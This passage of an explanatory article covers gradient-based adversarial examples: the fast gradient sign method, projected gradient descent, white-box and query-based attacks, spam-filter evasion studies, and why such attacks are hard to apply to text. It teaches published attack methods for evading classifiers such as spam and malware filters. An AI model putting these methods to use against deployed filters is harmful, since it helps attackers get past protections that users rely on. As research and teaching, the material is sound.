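# Gradient-based adversarial examples and their use against text classifiers

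## Classifiers, gradients and what an attacker may know

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier misclassifies it, while a person still interprets it as before. The alteration may be a faint pattern across all the pixels of a photograph, or a misspelt word or a few added words in an email. Adversarial machine learning studies learning systems whose inputs come partly from people trying to defeat them. Its earliest concerns were spam filters and malware detectors. Some attackers calculate the alteration from the classifier's derivatives, which requires a copy of the model. Others submit inputs and observe its outputs, practise on a substitute model, or guess.

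### How a text classifier arrives at a label

A text classifier is a function from a sequence of tokens to a list of scores, one per class. Tokens are the units of text the model reads, which can be characters, words or pieces of words. For a spam filter, the classes might be "spam" and "legitimate", and the filter assigns the label with the higher score.

Since the function does arithmetic, each token has to be turned into numbers. The simplest way is a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's position and 0 elsewhere. With a vocabulary of four words (free, meeting, money, Tuesday), "meeting" becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). One-hot vectors don't show which words are similar, because "free" is as far from "money" as from "Tuesday". Neural classifiers therefore multiply the one-hot vector by a table of learned numbers, which picks out one row of the table as the token's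 embedding. Words used in similar ways tend to have embeddings that are close together. Further layers combine the embeddings into class scores, which are usually then converted into probabilities that add up to 1.

The numbers in the table and in the layers are the model's parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the model is on a labelled example. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

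### Two gradients of the same loss

A gradient is a list of derivatives, each giving how fast the loss changes as one number changes. Training differentiates the loss with respect to the parameters while holding the example fixed. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and differentiate with respect to the example, which gives the input gradient. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) points out that back-propagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes either one.

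A spam filter with two features shows the difference. Let x₁ be the number of times a message contains "free" and x₂ the number of times it contains "meeting". The filter is a logistic classifier:

z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the probability of spam, and the parameters are the weights 2 and −1 and the constant 0.5. A spam message contains "free" once and "meeting" twice. Then z = 0.5 and p = 0.622, so the filter blocks the message, with a loss of −ln 0.622 = 0.474. The derivative of the loss with respect to z is p − 1 = −0.378, and the chain rule gives both gradients:

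- with respect to the weights: −0.378 × (1, 2) = (−0.378, −0.755)
- with respect to the input: −0.378 × (2, −1) = (−0.755, +0.378)

Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters against their gradient, which is a multiple of the message. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 2.04 and −0.92, the constant becomes 0.54, and p rises to 0.674. The attacker leaves the filter unchanged and raises the loss by moving the message along the input gradient, which is a multiple of the weights. In practice, this means using "free" less often and "meeting" more often.

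Multiplying the input gradient by a proposed change gives a first-order estimate of how much the change will alter the loss. For adding one more "meeting", the estimate is 0.378. The true rise is 0.500, because the loss follows a curve and the estimate follows a straight line. This edit lowers p to 0.378, and the message gets through. For deleting "free", the estimate is 0.755 and the true rise is 1.227. Both estimates are too low, but they rank the two edits correctly, which is what an attacker needs to choose between them. Computing the estimates requires knowing the weights 2 and −1. An attack that uses the target's architecture and parameters in this way, usually through the gradients, is a white-box attack.

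By the numbers, deleting "free" is the better move. It may also delete the offer that the sender wants to make.

### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example therefore meets three conditions: the model errs on the altered input, the alteration stays within a set limit, and a person's judgement of the input does not change.

An adversarial example must cause a new error, so messages the classifier already gets wrong don't count. Researchers therefore usually report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. An attack may aim for one particular wrong class or for any wrong class. In both cases the model has already been trained; tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning.

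The perturbation budget limits how far an attacker may change an input. Xu and colleagues define the task as finding an input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε that the classifier puts in a class other than the true one, where x is the original input, the double bars measure distance and ε is the budget. For images, the distance may be the largest change to any single pixel or the Euclidean length of all the changes together. For text, Belinkov and Glass (2018) observe in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that distance between two sentences is hard to define and that readers may notice even small edits. Researchers mostly count altered characters or words, or require replacements to resemble the original.

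An attacker can change text visibly without changing a reader's judgement of it. A reader sees that "vi@gra" is misspelt but still knows what is on sale. Limiting the number of changed words does not guarantee that the judgement stays the same, either. Removing "not" from "this film is not good" reverses the verdict, and a sentiment classifier that then switches its label has made no error. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) handles this by assigning a penalty to each change. Its spammer stops when the total penalty outweighs the benefit of evading the filter, since an email that no longer helps to sell the product is useless to its sender. The penalties stand in for a reader's judgement, but nobody in the experiments read the altered emails to check.

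One common definition of an adversarial example uses the smallest change that causes an error. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call this a misconception where security is concerned. The smallest change shows how sensitive a model is, but an attacker whose budget allows a larger change has no reason to stop at the decision boundary and will instead use the whole budget to make the model as confidently wrong as possible. They recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget. A success rate means very little without its budget, and two rates at different budgets cannot be compared.

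### Levels of attacker knowledge

Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. For attacks on a trained model, it is convenient to describe this knowledge by what the attacker can find out about the loss around a given input.

An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can compute the input gradient exactly and check the true effect of any edit in private. Biggio and Roli value this case mainly as a test, because it gives a worst-case estimate of the damage that attackers with less knowledge could do.

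In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks the target's parameters trains or borrows a substitute model, computes gradients on it, and hopes that the target makes the same mistakes. The attack needs data from a source similar to the target's, and it may need no contact with the target until the final attempt.

An attacker may instead see only the target's output scores. In the example above, this attacker could add "meeting", see the spam probability fall from 0.622 to 0.378, and so learn by trial what the gradient would have predicted. This takes one query for each candidate edit, whereas a single gradient is enough to rank them all.

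If the target returns only labels, most edits leave the output unchanged, and the attacker must first find a message close enough to the decision boundary that a one-word edit can change its label. Attacks that rely on either scores or labels are called query-based attacks.

Model-independent obfuscation requires the least knowledge of the classifier. The attacker consults no model and alters the text by a fixed rule or out of habit, for example by writing "viagra" as "vi@gra".

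Real attackers can combine these. Labels obtained from the target, for instance, can serve to train a better substitute.

Much of the literature calls any attack made with less than full knowledge of the model "black-box", but the term's meaning varies. Xu and colleagues use it for an attacker who can feed inputs to the model and observe the outputs. Belinkov and Glass use it for any attack made without the parameters, so they group typos modelled on human ones with methods that need the model's prediction scores. Biggio and Roli's "zero-knowledge" attacker also sends queries, but they note that any attacker knows what task the classifier performs, hence roughly what data it learned from, and has some idea which changes could affect its output. "Gray-box" also varies in meaning. For Biggio and Roli it covers an attacker with a substitute model, while Xu and colleagues mean someone who uses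 white-box access to train a generator of adversarial examples and then no longer needs the target model.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how much querying a filter helps an attacker. They tested attacks with and without queries against two filters trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. One was a naive Bayes filter, which derives a weight for each word from its frequency in spam and in legitimate mail. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which in this case was equivalent to logistic regression. Both attacks added "good" words to spam. The passive attacker had no contact with the filter and picked words that were common in ordinary English but rare in a public archive of spam. The active attacker could submit test messages and see the labels. This attacker found a message that the filter only just classified as spam, then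 added dictionary words to it one at a time and kept those that flipped the label. A slower version also identified which of these words had the most weight.

| Attacker's access | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No queries | 112 | 149 |
| Labels, first good words found | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
| Labels, best good words found | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

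The figures are the numbers of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. Those in the top row overstate how well an attacker without feedback would do, because each comes from the best of four word lists, and such an attacker could not have known which list to use. With the list drawn from Reuters news articles, an attacker needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against the maximum entropy filter. Words picked at random from a dictionary made the messages look more like spam. Even compared with the best list, an attacker who could query the maximum entropy filter needed only 9 words instead of 149. Both attackers are "black-box" under Belinkov and Glass's definition, but calling them both that would obscure this sixteenfold difference.

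### From spam filters to images

Lowd and Meek were partly answering Dalvi and colleagues, who a year earlier had treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary with complete information. The adversary knows every weight of a naive Bayes filter and looks for the changes that bring a message's score below the spam threshold with the least effort. If it can only add words, and each takes the same effort, its best strategy is to start with the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail. In the setting with the mildest penalty for false alarms, the filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the attack, all 481 after the adversary added up to 20 words per message, and 408 when the adversary could only swap words for synonyms. In a linear classifier, the derivative of the score with respect to a word is that word's weight, so choosing words by weight amounts to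 following the input gradient, although Dalvi and colleagues did not describe it that way. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that it was unrealistic to assume perfect knowledge of the classifier.

Nonlinear classifiers have this weakness too, although for some years it seemed possible that only linear ones did. Biggio and Roli report that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, found that their most aggressive evasion worked on 0.025% of the samples, and attributed the robustness to the nonlinearity. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers. When Biggio's group ran gradient descent directly on nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, the evasion succeeded. Šrndić and Laskov later used that method to break PDF detectors of the kind they had thought safe. Biggio and Roli have a stake in who came first, but the episode supports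 their more general point that the failure of an ill-suited attack is no evidence that a classifier would resist a suitable one.

The name "adversarial examples" came from researchers with a different purpose. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were studying what image networks learn, and asked for the smallest change r that would make a network assign image x to a chosen wrong class l:

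minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they replaced it with an easier one, minimising c|r| + loss(x + r, l). The first term keeps the change small, and the second moves the image towards the wrong class. They solved this for a given c with L-BFGS, an optimiser that evaluates the gradient many times, and used an outer search to vary c. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the outer search as looking for the c that gives the nearest successful image.

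The procedure found an adversarial example that was hard to distinguish from the original for every image tested on every network. On handwritten digits, changes with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable for people, but the classifier still got half of them right, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

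Some of the examples also fooled networks they weren't designed for, but how often they did so depended heavily on the size of the changes and on what the two networks had in common. Images built against one small digit network caused 26.2% errors in a network of a different shape trained on the same data, and 5.9% in a network of the same shape trained on entirely different data. Enlarging the changes from 0.06 to 0.1 raised those rates to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the same size caused fewer than 3% errors.

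Szegedy and colleagues speculated that adversarial examples sit in pockets of very low probability, which lie close to nearly every ordinary test image but almost never contain one. Their method was slow because it required a separate optimisation for each image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) disputed the earlier explanations and introduced the fast gradient sign method, which replaces this optimisation with a single step along the sign of the input gradient.

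## The fast gradient sign method and its linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave too much like linear functions. This explanation led them to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which has held up better than the explanation itself.

### Deriving the step

Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on an input x with true label y, and let g be the input gradient, ∇x J. An attacker who adds a change η to the input can estimate the new loss to first order:

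J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Suppose the budget allows every feature to change by up to ε in either direction. Each term of the sum involves only one feature, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ηᵢ = +ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is ηᵢ = −ε. Either way the term comes to ε|gᵢ|. Written for all features at once, the best change is

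η = ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y))

and the estimated rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives.

Taking the sign discards the size of each derivative, so a pixel that barely affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it strongly. This follows from the budget, which limits each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less does not allow another to change more. If the budget instead limited the Euclidean length of the whole change, the best step would be proportional to the gradient, and most of the change would go to the pixels with the largest derivatives.

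The attacker runs the model on the image, back-propagates the loss to the pixels, takes the sign of the gradient at each pixel, multiplies the signs by ε and adds the result to the image.

A linear classifier with 1,000 features shows how a small ε can change a prediction. Every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, a positive score means the correct class, and one input has a score of +2. With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every feature with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so all 1,000 changes lower it by 5, from +2 to −3. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities as the logistic spam filter did, the probability of the correct class drops from 0.88 to 0.05.

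Changing every feature by 0.1 in a random direction has almost no effect, even though each feature moves as far as it does under the attacker's pattern. The thousand contributions of +0.005 or −0.005 mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.005 × √1000, or about 0.16. A random pattern would flip the label only if this sum were more than twelve standard deviations from its average.

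### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on two standard image sets, MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Their models included a linear softmax classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels per class, and a maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

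| Classifier | Images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These error rates cover all test images, including those the classifier already got wrong, so they are higher than attack success rates would be. The difference is small because, before the attack, logistic regression misclassified only 1.6% of the 3s and 7s, and maxout networks of this kind misclassified only about 1% of the digits.

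MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1 and nearly all of them are close to one end or the other, so a budget of ε = 0.25 turns black into dark grey and white into light grey. People can see the change and still read the digit. An ε above 0.5 would make the test meaningless because an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 0.1 is on a different scale, because those images had been rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, which makes the budget about a fifth of a standard deviation. For a demonstration on a photograph from the much larger ImageNet collection, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and it was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading network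 of the time.

For logistic regression, the first-order estimate of the score is exact. The attack shifts every image's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and no other change of at most ε per pixel can shift it further, so 99% is the true worst-case error rate for that classifier. For the maxout networks, the attack maximises only an approximation of the loss, so their error rates are a lower bound on what the best attack with the same ε could achieve.

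Goodfellow and colleagues also used the method to test two competing ideas about what causes adversarial examples. The first was that each network has its own quirks, which would average out over many networks. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds misclassified 91.1% of examples built against the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those built against just one member. The second idea was that a model would resist the attack if it learned what real digits look like, not just how to tell them apart. A generative model of this kind misclassified 0.88% of clean images and 97.5% of altered ones.

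### The argument from linearity

The linear explanation starts from the limited precision of images. An 8-bit image discards detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not change when every pixel changes by less than that. A linear classifier's output can still change, because its score adds up the effects over all the pixels. Shifting each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by εmn, where n is the number of weights and m is their average magnitude. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

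To extend this explanation from linear models to neural networks, Goodfellow and colleagues needed a second premise, that networks behave almost linearly around ordinary inputs. They argued that designers make them so on purpose. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), now a standard component, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and is popular because networks built from it are easy to train. Designers who use curved units, such as sigmoids, tune them carefully to stay in the range where the curve is nearly straight. On this view, the near-linearity that makes networks easy to train also makes them vulnerable to adversarial examples.

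If both premises hold, one step along the signs of the gradient should be enough to fool the network, and adversarial examples should fill wide regions of the input space instead of the scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had imagined. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by moving an image of a 4 further and further along the sign direction and plotting the maxout network's score for each digit. The scores rose and fell in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels stayed the same over a wide range of ε.

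"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports support for the linear explanation from images of pure noise. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, so a model made of linear parts should give confident predictions on meaningless inputs. An ordinary maxout network gave more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of 10,000 random noise images. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near particular points in the input space, did so for none of them. Under the gradient attack, the RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images.

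The RBF comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. RBF networks generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deep ones, every model non-linear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its own training data. They therefore could not show that a strongly non-linear network can both classify well and resist the attack.

### The first explanation of transfer

The linear explanation was also the first to account for why an image altered to fool one network often fools another. Models that learn the same task from similar data should end up with similar weights, and therefore with similar gradients. If the models are nearly linear, a change made to fool one will also fool the second if it points roughly the same way as the second model's gradient and ε is large enough. If networks were instead highly non-linear and overfitted, there would be no reason for two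 of them to misclassify the same altered image, let alone agree on the wrong label.

An attack can transfer between classifiers whose weights match only roughly. Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size as the 1,000-feature classifier's, with the same signs on 750 features and opposite signs on 250. The attack built on the first classifier lowers the second one's score by 0.005 × (750 − 250) = 2.5. A score of +2 becomes −0.5, so the attack transfers. If the signs agree on only 600 features, the score falls by 1 and the label doesn't change until ε is doubled. This is consistent with Szegedy and colleagues' finding that somewhat larger changes transferred far more often.

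Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that all these networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they built adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. Among the examples that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that gap arises because the RBF network was fooled less often. Among the examples that fooled both the maxout network and the model compared with it, the agreement was 84.6% for the softmax classifier and 54.3% for the RBF network.

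The linear model agreed more often than the RBF network, as the hypothesis predicts. But the RBF network, meant as the non-linear control, still agreed 54.3% of the time, far above the one in nine expected if wrong digits were evenly distributed. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network also has a strong linear component. The agreement may just reflect similarities between digits that affect any classifier, such as a 4 resembling a 9 more than a 0. The experiment does support their limited claim that linearity accounts for a significant proportion of the shared mistakes, though it tested only one source network on one set of digits.

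### Do more dimensions make a model easier to fool?

The first premise holds exactly for a linear model whose weights stay the same size as inputs grow. It is less informative about whether larger inputs make a model more vulnerable, because the score before the attack is also a sum over features. If the example classifier grows to 2,000 features, the aligned step moves the score by 10 instead of 5. But if the new features are as informative as the old ones, the score also starts at +4 instead of +2, so the attacker needs ε = 0.04 to bring it to zero in both cases.

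Linearity doesn't guarantee adversarial examples. If a linear classifier puts all its weight on one feature, which is 0 for one class and 1 for the other, no change of 0.1 will fool it. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) reports that Tanay and Griffin (2016) challenged the linear explanation by constructing a linear classifier without adversarial examples and showing that vulnerability to them did not increase with the number of dimensions.

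Measurements on trained networks nonetheless suggest that dimension matters. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial examples consistently became easier to construct as the input dimension rose, across a range of architectures that included some designed for robustness. This supports the 2014 explanation's claim about dimension but not its claim about linearity, because the study builds on concentration of measure, a geometric argument that does not require linearity. When a boundary, straight or curved, divides a region of a very high-dimensional space into two sizeable parts, almost every point in the region lies close to the boundary.

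### How linear are networks near an image?

A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, so as an image moves along a straight path, the class scores change at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off, and then at a different rate. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) devised ExactLine, an algorithm that finds every such switch along a given path. They applied it to paths from images to their FGSM versions, choosing cases where the network classified the two differently, and compared each path with one from the same image in a random direction.

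The paths from the images to their altered versions crossed many linear pieces, which contradicts the strictest form of the linear explanation, where both lie on the same piece. The attack direction also tended to be less linear than the random one. In one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, the median image had 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance along the attack direction as along the random one. The middle half of the images ranged from 0.99 to 1.76 times as many, so some showed no difference.

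Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the strict form was too demanding, because a straight-line estimate would still be good if a path crossed a hundred pieces with almost the same slope. So they compared the gradient at the original image, the only one FGSM uses, with the gradients on the pieces further along the path, weighting each piece by its length. The average error was over 250%. They concluded that the experiment falsified the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation.

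That is fair for the strict form, although Goodfellow and colleagues' own plot already showed scores that bend. The 250% figure is stronger evidence, because it also counts against the milder claim that networks are linear enough for the gradient at the image to describe the whole path. Yet every path in the experiment ended at an image that the network misclassified, so FGSM had worked each time even though its approximation was poor. FGSM works if the loss is high enough at the end of the step, even if the slope changes many times along the way. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that the attack's effectiveness had sustained the linear explanation, and their results show why it should not have been taken as proof.

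They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input. The resistant networks were therefore more linear, so excessive linearity can't be the whole problem. In the original arithmetic, the effect of an attack depends on how steep the function is, and a linear function can be nearly flat. The weakness is better described as being too steep in too many directions than as being too linear. With weights of 0.005 instead of 0.05, for example, the 1,000-feature classifier would be just as linear, but an attack would lower its score by 0.5 instead of 5.

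### Projected gradient descent

If the slope changes along the way, an attacker does better to recompute it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small sign steps instead of a single large one. In the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point x₀ within the budget, so that every feature is at most ε from its original value.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
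3. Move every feature by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If any feature is now more than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇x J(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π stands for the projection. The attack increases the loss, but it is called projected gradient descent because it descends the negative of the loss. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. The steps add up to 0.4, so a pixel that kept moving the same way from its original value would exceed the limit of 0.3, and the projection would bring it back. The attacker can also restart from several random points and keep the best result.

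An invented network with two inputs and one ReLU shows what a single step can miss. Let a and b be the changes to the inputs, each limited to between −1 and 1, and let the wrong class's lead over the right one be

lead = −1.5 + 3a + b − 2 · max(0, a + b − 0.4)

The lead starts at −1.5, so the classifier is right. The attacker wants to make the lead positive. At the starting point the ReLU is off, and the derivatives of the lead with respect to a and b are 3 and 1. Both are positive, so FGSM sets a = 1 and b = 1. The first-order estimate of the new lead is −1.5 + 3 + 1 = +2.5. But the ReLU switches on along the way, so the true lead is −0.7 and the attack fails.

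PGD with steps of 0.25, starting from the unaltered input for simplicity, first moves to (0.25, 0.25), where the ReLU is already on and the derivatives have become 1 and −1. The next three steps therefore raise a and lower b, moving through (0.5, 0) and (0.75, −0.25) to (1, −0.5), where the lead is +0.8 and the classifier is wrong. The first gradient had the wrong sign for b over most of the distance, and only recomputing the gradient could reveal this.

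Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on two networks they had trained on PGD examples. These networks resist attack much better than ordinary ones, which makes the strength of an attack clear. The CIFAR-10 budget is 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

| Attack | Accuracy, MNIST (ε = 0.3) | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (ε = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) or 7 steps (CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
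| PGD, 100 steps (MNIST) or 20 steps (CIFAR-10) | 91.8% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts | 89.3% | – |

On MNIST, the strongest version of PGD caused errors on 10.7% of the images, and single-step FGSM caused errors on 4.4%. Testing this network with FGSM alone would have missed more than half of the errors that PGD can find. On an ordinary MNIST network at the same ε, FGSM cut accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, so additional steps could cause few further errors.

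PGD climbs a bumpy loss function and can end on a minor peak, so it wasn't guaranteed to do well. To find out how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of five images from each dataset. The runs ended at many different points, typically in perpendicular directions from the original image, but the loss at those points was nearly always about the same. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better points than PGD does. They acknowledged that a rare, much higher peak could still exist. An attack that doesn't follow gradients might find it.

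Some of the adversarial changes they found had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image. The first-order estimate predicts that such changes will lower the loss, but they raised it enough to cause an error. They also found that successful changes matched the original gradient less closely as the budget grew. With small budgets, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. Differences in ε therefore explain much of the dispute about linearity. The approximation that Goodfellow and colleagues relied on is reasonable very close to an image but gets worse with distance, and their MNIST budget of 0.25 was large.

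Iterative attacks have an advantage over single-step ones, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that the linear explanation struggles to account for this and that local non-linearity must be a critical factor. On a truly linear model, a single step is already optimal and further steps gain nothing, so the advantage of iteration rules out linearity as the complete explanation for real networks. It does not establish how much of the damage is due to the linear part, and on the ordinary MNIST network one step was enough for most of the damage.

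### Other explanations

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. According to Barati and colleagues' summary, training images contain features that are predictive but fragile. If f(x) is the value of such a feature and y is the label, either +1 or −1, then f(x) tends to have the same sign as y on ordinary images, so the average of y · f(x) is positive. An attacker's changes to the images lower this average and make the feature much less useful. Ilyas and colleagues found such features throughout standard datasets. Removing them from the training images produced classifiers that were less accurate but less vulnerable. A network that relies on a faint texture is therefore using a feature that its training rewarded, while people judge the image by other features.

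The linear explanation and the one based on fragile but predictive features can both be true of the same network. The εmn calculation shows how small changes to many inputs add up, but it doesn't explain why a classifier would spread its weight over a thousand weak features. The second explanation does. Each fragile but predictive feature helps a little on ordinary images, so training gives it some weight.

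The linear and fragile-feature explanations differ on transfer. If fragile features are the cause, two networks make the same mistakes because they learned the same features from similar data, whether or not either network is nearly linear. That would explain why the RBF network so often chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network, without assuming a hidden linear component. It would also explain how attacks can transfer between networks as nonlinear as those Sotoudeh and Thakur examined. On present evidence, fragile features explain transfer better, although much of this explanation comes from the older, linear one. Goodfellow and colleagues had already argued that models agree because they learn similar things from similar data.

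Tanay and Griffin proposed a geometric cause. If the training images hardly vary in some direction, tilting the decision boundary along that direction barely reduces training accuracy but can bring the boundary very close to the images, so that a small step in that direction crosses it. Barati and colleagues proposed another cause, based on how learning converges. With more data, a classifier's chance of error on a typical input can shrink faster than its largest possible error, so bad points remain even when they are rare. They illustrated this with polynomials and a small random network, but conceded that their account doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between architectures.

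Newer proposals concern how networks store what they learn. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that the main cause of adversarial examples may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so small changes to several of them can add up to a false signal for another. In toy models, they found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, an image network of realistic size, they tested only whether training for robustness changed superposition, and it did. This leaves open whether reducing superposition would make such a network robust. The 2026 paper on exponential misalignment attributes adversarial examples to the high dimensionality of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class, and concludes that a remedy would have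 to lower that dimensionality. Gorton and Lewis write that there is still no consensus on the mechanism.

### Cheaper ways to find the direction

Computing forty gradients per image is manageable for an attacker with one image, but it requires a lot of computation for someone who wants to generate adversarial examples throughout training. Researchers have therefore looked for directions that take less computation to find.

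Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, do not use the input gradient. In a piecewise linear network, the pattern of active units for an image determines which linear function the network applies to it. Their method approximates this function from the network's parameters and uses the approximation to find the sensitive directions. Training with it takes the equivalent of 2.8 PGD steps per epoch, 8.7 times less than 40-step adversarial training on MNIST. The method is still white-box because it requires the parameters. It also shows that a linear approximation is good enough to find small adversarial changes, which is consistent with what Mądry and colleagues saw at small budgets.

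In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) move the computation to before the attack. They optimised the numbers in classic edge-detection filters, which recompute each pixel from its immediate neighbours, to deceive image networks. Applying a finished filter takes one pass over the image and no gradient. Filters of only 3×3 pixels fooled different networks between 30% and 80% of the time, and filters learned on one network transferred well to others. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that adversarial changes would carry over from one image to the next, because the direction of a change matters more than the image it starts from. The filter results partly support this prediction, though a filter's effect still depends on where the edges are in each image.

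## Why gradients do not give words directly, and the first attempts

FGSM and PGD work on images because almost any small change to a pixel gives another valid pixel. Words are discrete. An attacker can replace "good" with "decent", but no word lies a tenth of the way between them.

### A step that lands between words

An attacker with the model's parameters can still compute an input gradient for text, because the classifier turns each word into an embedding and the loss is differentiable with respect to the embeddings. The difficulty is turning an altered embedding back into a word.

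Suppose a sentiment classifier represents each word by two numbers, and three of its words have these embeddings:

- good: (1, 1)
- decent: (0.6, 1.8)
- awful: (−2, 0.5)

The classifier correctly labels "a good film" as positive, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of "good" is (−2, 1). An FGSM step with ε = 0.1 moves the embedding to (0.9, 1.1), which raises the loss by about 0.3 to first order. But no word has that embedding. The nearest word is still "good", at a distance of 0.14, while "decent" is 0.76 away. Rounding to the nearest word therefore restores "good" and undoes the attack. "Decent" becomes the nearest word only when ε exceeds one third.

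Larger steps make the gradient less reliable. An attacker on images can keep steps small by choosing a small ε, but an attacker on text cannot, because the distance between two words is fixed. Going from "good" to "decent" takes a step of length 0.89, whatever the budget.

The gradient also contains no information about meaning. The first-order estimate is 1.6 for "decent" and 5.5 for "awful", but "awful" makes the review negative, so the result would not be an adversarial example.

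The same problem is clearer with one-hot vectors. Suppose an attacker takes a sign step of size ε on a character's one-hot vector and then picks the character with the largest entry. Up to ε = 0.5, this is always the original character, because its entry is at least 1 − ε and no other exceeds ε. With a larger ε, another character can replace it, but all the characters with positive derivatives then tie, so the attacker can't tell from the step which of them to use.

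In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) tried FGSM directly on a classifier that reads characters. This changed the label of a short description of a Suzuki motorcycle from "Means of Transportation" to "Company". The words remained, but a letter replaced every space, so the text became one long string. This would happen if the model represents a space as a list of zeros, since any step makes some letter's entry the largest. When they changed only the characters with the largest derivatives, the result was easier to read but still contained "purboce" for "purpose".

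*Elephant in the Room* (2020) likewise explains that gradient attacks designed for images could not be applied directly to text because an altered embedding might not correspond to any valid word.

### The number of combinations

An attacker could ignore the gradient and try every allowed replacement. If each of W words has T substitutes, there are T + 1 options at each position, counting the original word, and the number of altered texts is

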